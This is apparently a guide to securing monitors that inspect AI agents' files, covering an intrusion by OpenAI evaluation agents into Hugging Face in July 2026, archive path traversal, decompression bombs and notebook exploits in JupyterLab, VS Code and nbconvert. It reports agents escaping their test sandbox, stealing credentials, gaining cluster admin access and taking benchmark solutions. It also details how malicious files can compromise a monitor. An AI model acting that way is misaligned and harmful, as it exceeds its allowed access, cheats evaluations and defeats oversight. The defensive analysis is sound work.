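The model ran in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, which runs programs in pods, usually with one container each, and spreads the pods over machines called nodes. A pod is supposed to isolate its program from everything else on the node, but this one could reach Amazon's instance metadata service, an internal address that provides a rented machine with information about itself and temporary credentials. The model's code collected the node's credentials and used them to identify itself to the cluster as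 the node. It could then list the cluster's pods and read secrets, the Kubernetes term for stored items such as passwords and keys. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used these secrets to reach other customers' private models.

Wiz also looked at Spaces, where users host small applications. A user supplies a Dockerfile, a text file with instructions for building and starting the application. Commands that ran after the application started were well confined, but commands that ran during the build could reach an internal registry of finished applications from many customers. Wiz found that it could download or overwrite any of them.

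Wiz recommended a setting that stops pods from getting credentials from the metadata service, and requiring a login for the registry. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and had more thoroughly isolated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It had considered banning pickle but decided to keep supporting it for the time being, with scans and warnings. Neither company published technical details of the repairs. Hugging Face had started using Wiz's security products by then, so Wiz was not a disinterested judge of how well the repairs worked.

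### The preview service in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The models, working as agents, escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and tried to steal them.

The agents attacked the service that produces dataset previews. When somebody uploads a dataset, a program called a worker reads its files and settings, and Hugging Face shows the first rows on the dataset's page and through a public interface for other programs. The agents could therefore upload a file, wait for a worker to read it, and collect whatever appeared in the preview, without connecting to the worker directly. On 10 July an agent had found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, so the agents had accounts that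 could upload.

Hugging Face has described the entry routes in two ways. Its first disclosure, on 16 July, mentioned "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection, and called both code-execution paths. Readers took the first phrase to mean a dataset with its own Python program. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the attacker had either abused pickle or, more likely, asked for an old version of Hugging Face's `datasets` library.

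Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, corrected the first disclosure. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the route first described as a remote-code loader was a data file that made the worker read other files on its own disk. Only the template injection ran code. The later account is the better one to follow because it draws on the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered during its response, and because OpenAI describes the same flaws. Someone who read only the first disclosure might have switched off dataset programs on their own service and left the file-reading route open.

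### HDF5 files that point elsewhere

HDF5 is a file format for large scientific arrays, such as years of temperature readings. An HDF5 file normally contains a description of each array and the numbers themselves. With a feature called external raw storage, it can instead name another file that holds the numbers, so readings that an instrument has already written to disk don't need to be copied. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens the named file and returns its bytes as numbers.

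The library opens that file with the permissions of whoever is reading the dataset, and it can read any file as an array because every file is a series of bytes. On 11 July an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that listed the location of its numbers as a special file where Linux stores the running program's environment variables. The worker read the special file and returned its contents as the dataset's first rows. The agent only had to turn the numbers back into text to read the worker's secrets. Hatagale adds in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents obtained the worker's source code in the same way.

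Hugging Face's `datasets` library had a list of approved sites from which a dataset could get its data. The library had earlier refused when the agents tried to make a worker fetch the cloud metadata address, which was not on the list. As Hatagale explains, the list covered only web addresses, so the library never checked paths on the worker's own disk against it.

HDF5 worked as designed here, but the file's author had no right to see the result. A service that accepts files from strangers therefore has to refuse external references or allow only those that point to other files in the same upload.

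Later that day an agent used HDF5 to make a worker return a piece of its own memory. OpenAI calls this a heap over-read, in which a program reads past the end of an object in the heap, the memory it sets aside while running, and returns the bytes stored next to it. The usual cause is using a size written in the file without checking it, which the safetensors rule on offsets prevents. Blocking external references would not have stopped this leak. OpenAI describes the leaked segment as limited, but does not identify its contents or the faulty code.

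### A metadata field that ran code

The agents ran commands through fsspec, a Python library that lets programs read many kinds of storage in the same way. Its ReferenceFileSystem feature takes a descriptor that lists pieces of other files and presents those pieces as separate files. Each entry gives a location, a starting position and a length. A descriptor for a big dataset can have thousands of nearly identical entries, so its author may instead write a template in Jinja, the language also used for chat templates. A legitimate template might calculate each starting position by multiplying the entry's number by 1,000.

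In the agents' dataset, a field that should have produced a starting byte position contained a Jinja expression that escaped the template to run Python code. The preview worker evaluated the expression and so ran the agents' code. Transformers processes chat templates in a sandbox to prevent this, but the preview worker had no sandbox, perhaps because a field for byte positions seems an unlikely place for code.

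Hatagale suggests a test for other services that read descriptors like this one. The service's owner puts a simple sum, written as a template expression, into a data field. If the service returns the answer instead of the original text, it is evaluating untrusted input as a template.

An agent confirmed that the template flaw could run a command before any agent used it to run one on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's record of events gives these times:

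| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:35 | An agent uploads the HDF5 file with the external reference |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its environment variables |
| 11 July, 05:04 | An agent posts the credentials where other agents can read them |
| 11 July, 15:04 | The memory leak works on a worker |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The template flaw runs its first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 20:18 | An agent extracts a key to Hugging Face's private staff network |
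| 12 July, around midnight | An agent lists about 54 clusters and other Kubernetes destinations |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The agents connect a server they had taken over from an unrelated third party to the staff network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | The agents download private source code |

Eleven and a half hours passed between the first leaked secrets and the first command. The security company Elastic advises people who run such workers to look for one that suddenly starts a shell or a download program. This check is useful against the template attack, but it would have detected nothing during those eleven and a half hours, when the workers were only opening files and returning rows.

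### From one worker to several clusters

An agent used the template flaw to install a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, the program downloaded a list of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have interrupted this, as with the code that the ARTEX agent uploaded. The agents also had other channels, so closing any one of them would have achieved little. Hatagale mentions text-sharing sites and more than 100 single-use addresses at a public service for recording web requests.

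The compromised workers could reach the cloud metadata service and collect their nodes' credentials. Wiz had exploited the same weakness in 2024, and Hugging Face had reported it fixed. Either the fix covered only the service that ran models, or it was no longer in place.

These credentials gave little access on their own. OpenAI describes one agent, running on GPT-5.6, that used the template flaw on a different worker and obtained the credentials of that worker's node. The agent could then read information about that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for broader listings and for secrets.

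Other agents got further because some of Hugging Face's internal programs had more permissions than they needed. According to Hatagale, the software that attaches storage to pods was allowed to create new pods anywhere in its cluster, and no rule rejected pods with full access to the node, the machine they run on. An agent used that software's identity to create such pods and become root, the account that controls everything on a machine, on 11 nodes. Its program restarted itself if somebody deleted the pod. Outside researchers who studied the agents' files found three independent routes to root, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored post about their work, so closing only the storage route would probably not have kept the agents off the nodes.

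The most damaging find was a single Kubernetes secret that contained 136 keys. One gave access to the staff network. Another belonged to an access broker, the internal tool that connects employees to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker one shared credential with the highest level of permission on all the clusters, so stealing that credential gave full access to every cluster. Hatagale reports that an agent gained administrator access to two clusters within a second of each other.

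OpenAI describes the same step a little more narrowly. It reports that the agent had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which it used to list the cluster's contents, and a pod with control of the host machine in another. By either account, the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents used the staff network to get around the protections on Hugging Face's source code and downloaded four private repositories. They used a stolen signing key to issue themselves a valid token and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, an older benchmark related to ExploitGym. They also modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal there, which made Hugging Face's automatic build system run a small program of theirs. Somebody closed the proposal before any of it entered a released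 product.

Akamai, a company that runs and protects websites, says in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* that no step in the attack would have looked out of place in a 2015 security test. Hugging Face came to a similar view. It writes, in conclusions that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws, and that the difference was volume. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. Most were unsuccessful, but the agents could fail thousands of times and keep trying.

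### What the agents took and left behind

The agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face found no other affected customer models, datasets or packages, apart from operational records about searches. It also found no bulk copying of its databases. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions that such findings are limited to the records the company examined. The absence of a bulk copy in the logs doesn't prove that no other data was taken.

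Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Hatagale offers some support for this. Every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud provider used a test mode, which reports whether a request would be allowed but doesn't carry it out.

The outside researchers were less reassured, because the tools they found could search backup copies of hard drives and the start-up logs of virtual machines, and one tried to open a database. None of this was needed to find benchmark solutions, and the researchers could not have distinguished the toolkit from one used by an attacker with much wider aims. Both views may be right, since an agent that doesn't know where the solutions are has a reason to look everywhere.

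The agents also exposed stolen files by storing them, along with their tools, in public Hugging Face repositories. The researchers found two of these repositories and retrieved 510 files, covering about eight and a half hours of the attack. The files included a cloud credential that was still valid when an agent uploaded it and a database credential that will work until somebody replaces it. Anyone watching the repositories could have taken them. To check for malware, Hugging Face sends uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs and keeps copies for its subscribers, so any stolen secrets that passed through the scan remained available there too.

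### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. The company uses a language model to search its security records for important signals, and the model linked several that together indicated an intrusion. But Hatagale reports that the system did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call staff. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face says it responded the following week. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC on the Monday, so the agents probably had most of the weekend before anyone intervened.

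To work out what had happened, Hugging Face gave more than 17,000 recorded events to AI models. It first used other companies' commercial models, which refused much of the work because the records were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hatagale reports that GLM-5.2 decoded files the agents had scrambled and recovered about four times as much as the first pass. A monitor that examines malicious files could face the same refusals, so Hugging Face recommends having a capable local model ready beforehand.

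When Hugging Face published its first disclosure, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried out the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the ExploitGym runs, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials as part of its response, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the findings publicly on 21 July.

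### What they changed

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters will accept, which relates directly to how the agents gained root access. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes, any day of the week. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

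Its published priorities for other defenders include using short-lived credentials, narrowing access and blocking the metadata service. Hatagale adds that secrets should not be stored in environment variables, because every program that a worker starts inherits them and a file-reading flaw can expose them all at once. The SFconvertbot token was also in an environment variable. If the preview worker had held no valuable secrets, the agents would have gained little from exploiting its HDF5 flaw.

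OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluation, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the attacking. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

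OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run after an alert, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

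## Archives that write files outside their folder

In the July attack, an HDF5 file made Hugging Face's worker read a file that wasn't part of the upload. An archive, which bundles many files into one, can make the program unpacking it write a file outside the intended folder. Monitors routinely unpack archives because agents deliver their work as ZIP or tar files, and many model formats, including PyTorch checkpoints, are archives.

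An archive stores a name and the contents of each file in it. The name can include folders, as in `results/chart.png`. To unpack the archive, a program joins each name to a destination folder and writes the contents at the resulting path. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so a name containing them can lead back out of the destination. Suppose a monitor unpacks an archive into `/home/monitor/unpacked`:

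| Name in the archive | Where the file lands |
|---|---|
| `results/chart.png` | `/home/monitor/unpacked/results/chart.png` |
| `../notes/today.txt` | `/home/monitor/notes/today.txt` |
| `/home/monitor/notes/today.txt` | `/home/monitor/notes/today.txt` |

In the second row, the joined path is `/home/monitor/unpacked/../notes/today.txt`, and the dots cancel out `unpacked`. The third name is an absolute path, which starts from the top of the disk, so Python's function for joining paths ignores the destination. If the monitor already has a file called `today.txt` in its notes folder, the unpacker overwrites it.

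A program can prevent this by working out each file's final path and refusing any that falls outside the destination folder. Checking only for names that begin with dots isn't enough, because the dots can come later, as in `results/../../notes/today.txt`.

### Why links make the check harder

Tar archives can also contain symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another path. For example, an archive might start with a link called `photos` that leads to `/home/monitor/notes`, followed by an ordinary file called `photos/today.txt`. If the monitor checks both names before unpacking, `photos` doesn't exist yet, so the file appears to belong inside the destination folder. The unpacker then creates the link, follows it and writes the file into `/home/monitor/notes`.

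To catch this in advance, the monitor would have to simulate how every entry changes the disk, including links that pass through other links. In *PEP 706*, a formal proposal to change Python, Viktorin (2023) considers this too much to expect of users. Banning all links would break some legitimate archives, such as a backup of a workstation whose settings include links.

### How a written file becomes running code

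An attacker who can only write files may still be able to run code, because many programs load code from files that their user can change. If the attacker overwrites one of these files, the new code runs the next time the program starts.

Schulz (2022), in *Tarfile*, demonstrated this for the security company Trellix on Spyder, a program for writing scientific Python code. Spyder saves a user's variables in a tar archive that people can share, and unpacks the archive into a temporary folder when someone imports it. The researchers made an archive that also replaced one of Spyder's program files, outside that folder. On Windows, this file was in the user's folder and could be changed without administrator rights. The import worked normally, and the next time Spyder started, it displayed the researchers' message.

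Spyder's archives contain a pickle file, so an attacker might have been able to run code without overwriting anything. But the overwritten program file stays on the machine after the import and runs every time the program starts. A monitor that watches for new processes or network connections while it unpacks an archive would detect neither. The attacker could also do damage without running code, for instance by overwriting the monitor's earlier reports or its list of approved functions.

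### Python's tarfile module

Python's developers knew about this weakness in `tarfile`, the module that unpacks tar files, for more than 15 years before they changed it. In August 2007 Jan Matejek warned on their mailing list that an archive could overwrite the system's password file if an administrator unpacked it. Löwis (2007), in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, replied, "I must admit I fail to see the bug". Löwis argued that if an archive contains an instruction to overwrite a file, the module should carry it out, and that administrators should be more careful. Three days later, Löwis accepted that the same behaviour would be a flaw in GNU tar, the usual Linux tool, because GNU tar is not supposed to write outside its folder, but maintained that `tarfile` was working as intended.

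The module's maintainer, Gustäbel (2007), was more concerned, reporting in *tarfile insecure pathname extraction* that the module checked neither names nor links, and attaching a draft fix. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2007-4559, but the default behaviour did not change, and the documentation warned users never to unpack untrusted archives without inspecting them first.

Löwis's argument makes sense for an administrator restoring a backup, who wants every file back where it was. It works less well when a library unpacks a stranger's archive for a user who may not know that the file is an archive. Viktorin adds that the documentation never made clear what to inspect, so many programmers skipped the check or got it wrong.

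With GitHub's help, Trellix (2022) counted about 588,000 public repositories that used `tarfile`. In a smaller sample, 61 percent of the files that used the module were vulnerable. Applying that rate to all the repositories gives about 359,000, and Trellix published an estimate of over 350,000.

Trellix's estimate counts projects that contained the unsafe code, and fewer were open to attack. Its search tool looked for patterns in source code and couldn't detect whether a program opened archives from untrusted sources. In the Python forum thread *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a participant complained that somebody had twice sent the Pygments project the same fix for code that wasn't security-sensitive. Trellix later reported patching about 61,000 projects through GitHub, roughly a sixth of its estimate.

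### The extraction filters

Patching projects one at a time doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistake in new ones. Viktorin, who works for the software company Red Hat, proposed changing Python itself. The proposal, PEP 706, added filters, which examine each entry just before the module unpacks it. A filter can therefore check any links that earlier entries have already created instead of simulating them. But if it refuses the fiftieth entry, the first 49 may already be on the disk, and Python leaves them for the user to clean up.

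| Filter | Files that would land outside the folder | Links that lead outside it | Device files and pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fully_trusted` | Writes them | Creates them | Creates them |
| `tar` | Refuses them | Creates them, but doesn't write through them | Creates them |
| `data` | Refuses them | Refuses them | Refuses them |

Unix programs use device files to communicate with hardware and pipes to communicate with each other. The `tar` and `data` filters also remove a leading slash from a name, so the file in the third row of the earlier table would be extracted inside the destination folder. The `data` filter also ignores the file owners recorded in the archive.

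Python 3.12 introduced the filters in 2023. To give programmers time to adapt, if a program didn't choose a filter, versions 3.12 and 3.13 displayed a warning but still treated the archive as fully trusted. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, `data` became the default in version 3.14, released in October 2025. On earlier versions, a monitor has to request `filter='data'` each time it unpacks an archive.

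Viktorin didn't propose filters for ZIP files because Python's ZIP module already behaved much like the `data` filter. But on Windows, `shutil.unpack_archive`, which unpacks several archive formats, could write files outside the destination folder if their names in a ZIP file included a drive letter. Python's developers fixed this in August 2026.

### Flaws in the filters

On 3 June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* disclosed that malicious archives could get past the module's filters. The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere the user could, even with the `data` filter on. Three others let archives create links that led outside the destination folder or change the permissions and other metadata of files outside it. The fifth affected programs that told the module to skip refused entries and continue,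 because the module unpacked those entries anyway.

Ignoring the announcement didn't protect people who used no filter, because an archive could already write anywhere on their machines. The developers also published a temporary workaround for people who couldn't upgrade and replaced its code 25 minutes later. GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-4517* lists the first fixed versions as 3.9.23, 3.10.18, 3.11.13, 3.12.11 and 3.13.4.

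One of those repairs was incomplete. In June 2026, Python's *Security-announce* (2026) reported a new way around it, CVE-2026-11940, that uses hard links. A hard link gives an existing file a second name. When `tarfile` couldn't create the hard link, it copied the original entry in its place. If that entry was a symbolic link several folders down, the filter checked it at that location, but the module recreated it nearer the top. As with Diffusers, the program used something other than what it had checked. A link that leads up two folders stays inside the destination if it starts from `a/b/`, but leads outside from the top.

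CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026) lists fixed versions for each branch of Python: 3.10.21, 3.11.16, 3.12.14, 3.13.15 and 3.14.7. The first three came out in August as source code only, so their users have to compile them or wait for a supplier to do it. These releases also fixed CVE-2026-7774, in which a link with an empty name or one that looked like a folder could redirect later files.

Later that August, Python (2026) disclosed a milder flaw, CVE-2026-19672. An archive could create empty folders outside the destination, because Python checked the resolved path but created the folders from the original name. An attacker has to know the destination folder's name to exploit this, so a monitor that unpacks every archive into a new folder with a random name is not exposed. Starting with an empty folder also prevents an archive from using links already there.

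The documentation still warns that no filter blocks every dangerous feature. For example, a tar file can contain several entries with the same name, and later ones replace earlier ones. On Windows and most Macs, `Model.py` can also replace `model.py`. A monitor that reads only the first copy hasn't checked the file that remains on the disk. Two programs may also interpret the same entry differently. In CVE-2025-13462, `tarfile` could misread a crafted archive that other programs read correctly.

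If the monitor needs only a few files, it can avoid most of these problems by not unpacking the archive. Python can read an entry's contents into memory, and the monitor can then save them under a name it sets itself, so the name in the archive doesn't determine where the file goes.

### The same fault in model tools

NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building speech and language models, saves a model as a tar archive with the extension .nemo. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) describes how the company's researchers put a harmless text file into such an archive under a name containing `../`, which refers to the parent folder. When they loaded the archive as a model, NeMo unpacked it and wrote the text file to a folder elsewhere on the disk. A user loading a model would have no reason to think about this unpacking step.

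NVIDIA gave the flaw, CVE-2024-0129, a severity of 6.3 out of 10 and warned that it could lead to code execution and data tampering, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0129* (2024). The score is for an attacker who already has an account on the machine. It probably understates the danger to a monitor that loads strangers' models, because a stranger can supply the archive without one. The flaw affects all versions before r2.0.0rc0, in which NVIDIA (2024) fixed it.

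Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, had the same weakness in versions before 0.1.47, which could write a ZIP file's contents outside the intended folder (CVE-2024-45436). Ollama is written in Go, so improvements to Python's modules would not have helped.

In Keras, the `get_file` function, which downloads a file and can also unpack it, called Python's tar module without the `data` filter. The Keras developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-12060, in version 3.12. Upgrading Python from 3.13.3 to 3.13.4 would have repaired the filter, but an older Keras would still not have used it. A monitor therefore has to keep both Python and Keras up to date.

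### Archives that exhaust the unpacker

An archive can also stop a monitor without writing files outside its folder. Compression replaces repeated data with a short description of the repetition, so a small archive can expand into an enormous file of zeros. Security engineers call an archive designed to expand like this a decompression bomb.

The compression ratio is the unpacked size divided by the packed size. For example, a 10-megabyte archive containing ten 1-gigabyte files of zeros unpacks to 10,000 megabytes, so its ratio is 1,000. A monitor with 50 gigabytes of free disk space would run out after unpacking five such archives.

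Nesting these archives makes the problem worse. An outer archive holding ten of them, each 10 megabytes, appears to contain 100 megabytes. Each inner archive unpacks to 10 gigabytes, so unpacking everything produces 100 gigabytes, and another layer of ten would make it 1,000. A tool that allowed 20 gigabytes per archive would accept all ten inner archives. The tool therefore has to apply one limit to the total from all layers.

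A limit on the compression ratio is useful for some files but not others. PyTorch normally stores weights uncompressed, so a checkpoint with a ratio far above 1 is odd. But a long log file may also have a high ratio, because its lines are nearly identical.

Python's filters don't protect against decompression bombs. The documentation recommends limits on the number of files, their individual and total sizes and the length of their names, but doesn't suggest values. These depend on what the monitor expects to receive. If the company in the opening example expects a 300-megabyte classifier, a notebook and a PDF in one archive, it might choose these:

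| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total unpacked size, all layers | 1 GB | Leaves room for the expected files but protects the disk |
| Size of one file | 500 MB | Stops one huge file before it uses up the total |
| Number of files, all layers | 1,000 | Millions of empty files can overwhelm a disk while taking up little space |
| Nesting | Two layers | The checkpoint is itself a ZIP archive inside the delivered one |
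| Length of a name or link | 200 characters | Very long paths can cause errors in other programs |
| Time | Five minutes | Some malformed archives never finish |

The tool should count bytes as it unpacks them, because an archive's author can falsify the sizes it lists. The operating system should enforce separate limits on disk, memory and processor time in case the tool's counting fails. When an archive reaches any limit, the tool should stop, delete what it has unpacked and report that it reached no verdict.

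The time limit has to start before unpacking begins. In CVE-2025-8194, a tar file with a negative offset sent `tarfile` into an endless loop, and Python's developers warned that this could happen even when a program only listed the archive's contents. A monitor that inspected archives before unpacking them, as recommended in the documentation, could therefore have hung during the inspection. Python's developers fixed another endless loop in 2026, in the mode that reads an archive as a continuous stream.

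Retrying after an error can also be dangerous. In June 2026, Python's developers disclosed a memory bug in its bzip2 decompressor. If a program caught an error and kept using the same decompressor, the decompressor could write outside its allotted memory and crash. A monitor that retries should do so in a new process.

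## Notebooks that attack the program displaying or testing them

After unpacking its agent's archive, the company in the opening example has to judge a notebook. Most notebooks use the format of Jupyter, an open-source project that also makes JupyterLab, a program for editing and running them. JupyterLab's interface is a web page in the user's browser. A server, often on the same machine, runs the notebook's code in a process called a kernel and sends the results back to the page.

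### What the file contains

A notebook file is a JSON document. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* lists its top-level entries as metadata, two version numbers and a list of cells. A cell contains code, raw text or Markdown. Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, and it can include HTML, the language of web pages. A code cell also stores the outputs of its last run, which can be plain text or richer content such as images, HTML and JavaScript (the scripting language of web pages).

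The agent's notebook might include these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The title "Classifier report" |
| Markdown cell | "The classifier is 94 percent accurate." |
| Code cell, source | `print(accuracy)` |
| Code cell, stored output | `0.94` |

The notebook format doesn't tie a stored output to the code that supposedly produced it, so the agent could have typed 0.94 into the file without running anything.

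Reading a notebook as JSON is the safest way to examine it, because a JSON parser treats its contents as text and numbers. Displaying the notebook is riskier, because the browser makes its stored HTML part of a live page, where it can send commands to the server. Running the notebook is riskier still, because its code can do anything the user can.

### Jupyter's trust model

Jupyter's developers have a rule that no code should run just because a user has opened a notebook somebody else wrote. Once the user chooses to run the code, Jupyter treats it as trusted, and the developers don't want to limit what it can do.

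Jupyter signs notebooks to identify a user's own work. When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from the contents and a secret key, and stores it in a database that only that user can change. If the signature still matches when the user next opens the file, Jupyter trusts the stored outputs. The signature isn't stored in the file, so a notebook from anyone else, even a close colleague, is untrusted.

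In an untrusted notebook, JupyterLab blocks interactive outputs, doesn't run stored JavaScript, and sanitizes HTML by removing anything that could run a script. It sanitizes Markdown cells even in a trusted notebook.

A user can lift the restrictions with the Trust Notebook command. Scripts in the outputs can then run in JupyterLab's page, which can send code to the kernel, so trusting a notebook effectively lets its author run code on the machine. Running a cell by hand also marks that cell as trusted, according to JupyterLab's documentation.

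A user can run any code cell in an untrusted notebook, and the code has the same access as it would in a trusted one. Leaving a notebook untrusted therefore protects a monitor only while it displays the notebook, and only if the sanitizer works.

### Opening a notebook in JupyterLab

In August 2021 JupyterLab's developers fixed CVE-2021-32797, a flaw in the sanitizer. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-32797*, JupyterLab did not clean one attribute of HTML forms, so an untrusted notebook could run code as soon as a user opened it. Guillaume Jeanne of Google found the flaw, and GCVE's *GHSA-4952-P58Q-6CRX* (2021) lists fixed versions for five release lines, the newest being 3.1.4.

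Two flaws that the developers fixed in spring 2026 required one click from the user. JupyterLab lets a button in a document trigger one of its own commands. According to OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg*, the sanitizer was designed to leave such buttons working, but the code that handled clicks never checked whether a button belonged to JupyterLab or to an untrusted notebook. A stored output could therefore display a button that looked like part of JupyterLab and ran the attacker's code when clicked.

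The related flaw, CVE-2026-40171, let an attacker use a button to steal the token that a browser uses to log in to the Jupyter server. With the token, the attacker could read and change the user's files, run code in open kernels and start a command line. OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026) credits Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks systems to test them.

Jupyter's *Security releases* announced fixes for both in JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6. These versions also have a setting that turns the buttons off, and a monitor loses very little by using it. Another display flaw, in JupyterLab's image viewer, followed in August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) reports that a malicious image could run code on the server if the user opened it in the viewer and then in a new browser tab. The fixes are in 4.5.10 and 4.6.2, so a monitor that last upgraded in the spring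 is exposed again.

### Opening a notebook in Visual Studio Code

Many programmers open notebooks in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, which displays them in its own way. A vulnerability, CVE-2022-41034, let links in a notebook make the editor run commands, including dangerous ones. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Visual Studio Code* (2022) warned that an attacker could take over the user's computer and any others connected to it through the editor's remote-work feature. The browser-based versions were more exposed than the desktop program.

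Microsoft's advisory *GHSA-q6rv-h25q-6pj6* lists 1.71.1 as the first fixed version, while CERT-EU lists 1.72. The fix checks the repository address in links that direct the editor to copy a code repository.

VS Code displays a notebook's contents in an isolated frame so that a script in the notebook can't reach the editor itself. Microsoft's *GHSA-p996-wrgh-crrj* describes a flaw in version 1.74.2 and earlier that let a script run in this frame when a user opened a notebook, even in a folder the user had not marked as trusted. Microsoft said an attacker might combine it with another flaw to get out of the frame. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) demonstrated such a combination, starting from a different bug in how the editor displayed a notebook's error messages. The attack ran commands on the user's machine despite Restricted Mode, VS Code's setting for browsing unfamiliar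 code.

A script may be able to do harm without running commands on the user's machine. On 2 June 2026 the researcher Ammar Askar published an attack on github.dev, a version of VS Code that runs in the browser. According to The Next Web's *One click on GitHub.dev is all it takes to hand over your private repositories* (2026), GitHub gave each session a token that covered every repository the user could reach, not only the one on the screen. A script hidden in a notebook could send fake key presses from its frame to the main editor. The script used these key presses to accept the installation of an extension, which then stole the token.

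Microsoft fixed the flaw the next day, SecurityWeek reports, and the desktop program was not affected. A reviewer who had opened an agent's notebook this way could have given its author access to all the company's private code. Several AI coding tools are built from VS Code's source code, so a monitor that uses one also has to check that the tool's developer has adopted VS Code's fixes.

### Converting a notebook

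A monitor might try to avoid these programs by converting the notebook to a web page or a PDF. Jupyter's tool for this, nbconvert, doesn't run the notebook's code unless the user asks it to. But it does act on other parts of the file, and researchers have found several ways to exploit this.

| Flaw | Conversion | What a malicious notebook could do | Fixed by version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32862 | To HTML | Run scripts in the browser of anyone viewing the page | 6.5.1 |
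| CVE-2025-53000 | To PDF, on Windows | Cause a program planted in the same folder to run | 7.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-39377 | To Markdown | Write files outside the output folder | 7.17.1 |
| CVE-2026-39378 | To HTML, with images embedded | Copy private files into the page | 7.17.1 |

The 2021 entry covers sixteen places where nbconvert copied text from a notebook into a web page without making it harmless. GitHub Security Lab found ten in stored outputs, four in metadata fields (including the notebook's title), and one each in Markdown and raw cells. Deleting the stored outputs would therefore have left six ways to attack.

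The lab thought that four of the sixteen were probably intentional, because HTML output is supposed to appear as HTML. nbconvert now has an option to sanitize it. According to Jupyter's *Configuration options*, the option is off by default, and sites that display other people's notebooks should turn it on. If the company showed converted notebooks on an internal review site with the option off, and the site didn't block scripts in some other way, a script in the agent's notebook could use the reviewer's login to approve the agent's work.

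CVE-2025-53000 is a flaw in how nbconvert finds Inkscape, a drawing program it uses to prepare some images for a PDF. nbconvert searched for Inkscape by name, and on Windows the search included the current folder. If that folder held a script with the right name, Windows ran it instead (CIRCL, *ghsa-xm59-rqc7-hhvf*, 2025). The attack needs the script as well as the notebook, but an agent that delivers its notebook in an archive can put both in the same folder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53000* (2025) gives the fixed version.

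The two flaws from 2026 are path traversal flaws. Hack The Box's *The Notebook You Trust Could Be Reading Your Secrets* (2026) describes how one of the security training company's researchers found them while testing a notebook conversion service. A Markdown cell can refer to an image by its path, and nbconvert copied the bytes of whatever file was at that path into the page. The attacker must then obtain the page, so this mainly endangers services that return the result to the uploader, as Hugging Face's preview service did with the agents' HDF5 file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39378* adds that image embedding is off by default.

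The file-writing flaw resembles the archive attacks. A notebook can carry attachments, and nbconvert saved each one under the name given in the notebook, even if that name pointed to another folder. The researcher reported both flaws on 15 January, and even a fully updated monitor was vulnerable until Jupyter released the fix twelve weeks later, on 8 April.

### Checking a notebook

In the opening example, the monitor is checking whether the agent's code really gives an accuracy of 94 percent. It can do this without displaying or converting the notebook.

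**1. The monitor isolates the file.** It copies only `report.ipynb` from the archive into a new, empty folder and keeps the original unchanged as a record of what the agent submitted.

**2. Extract the code as text.** A short Python script is enough:

```python
import json

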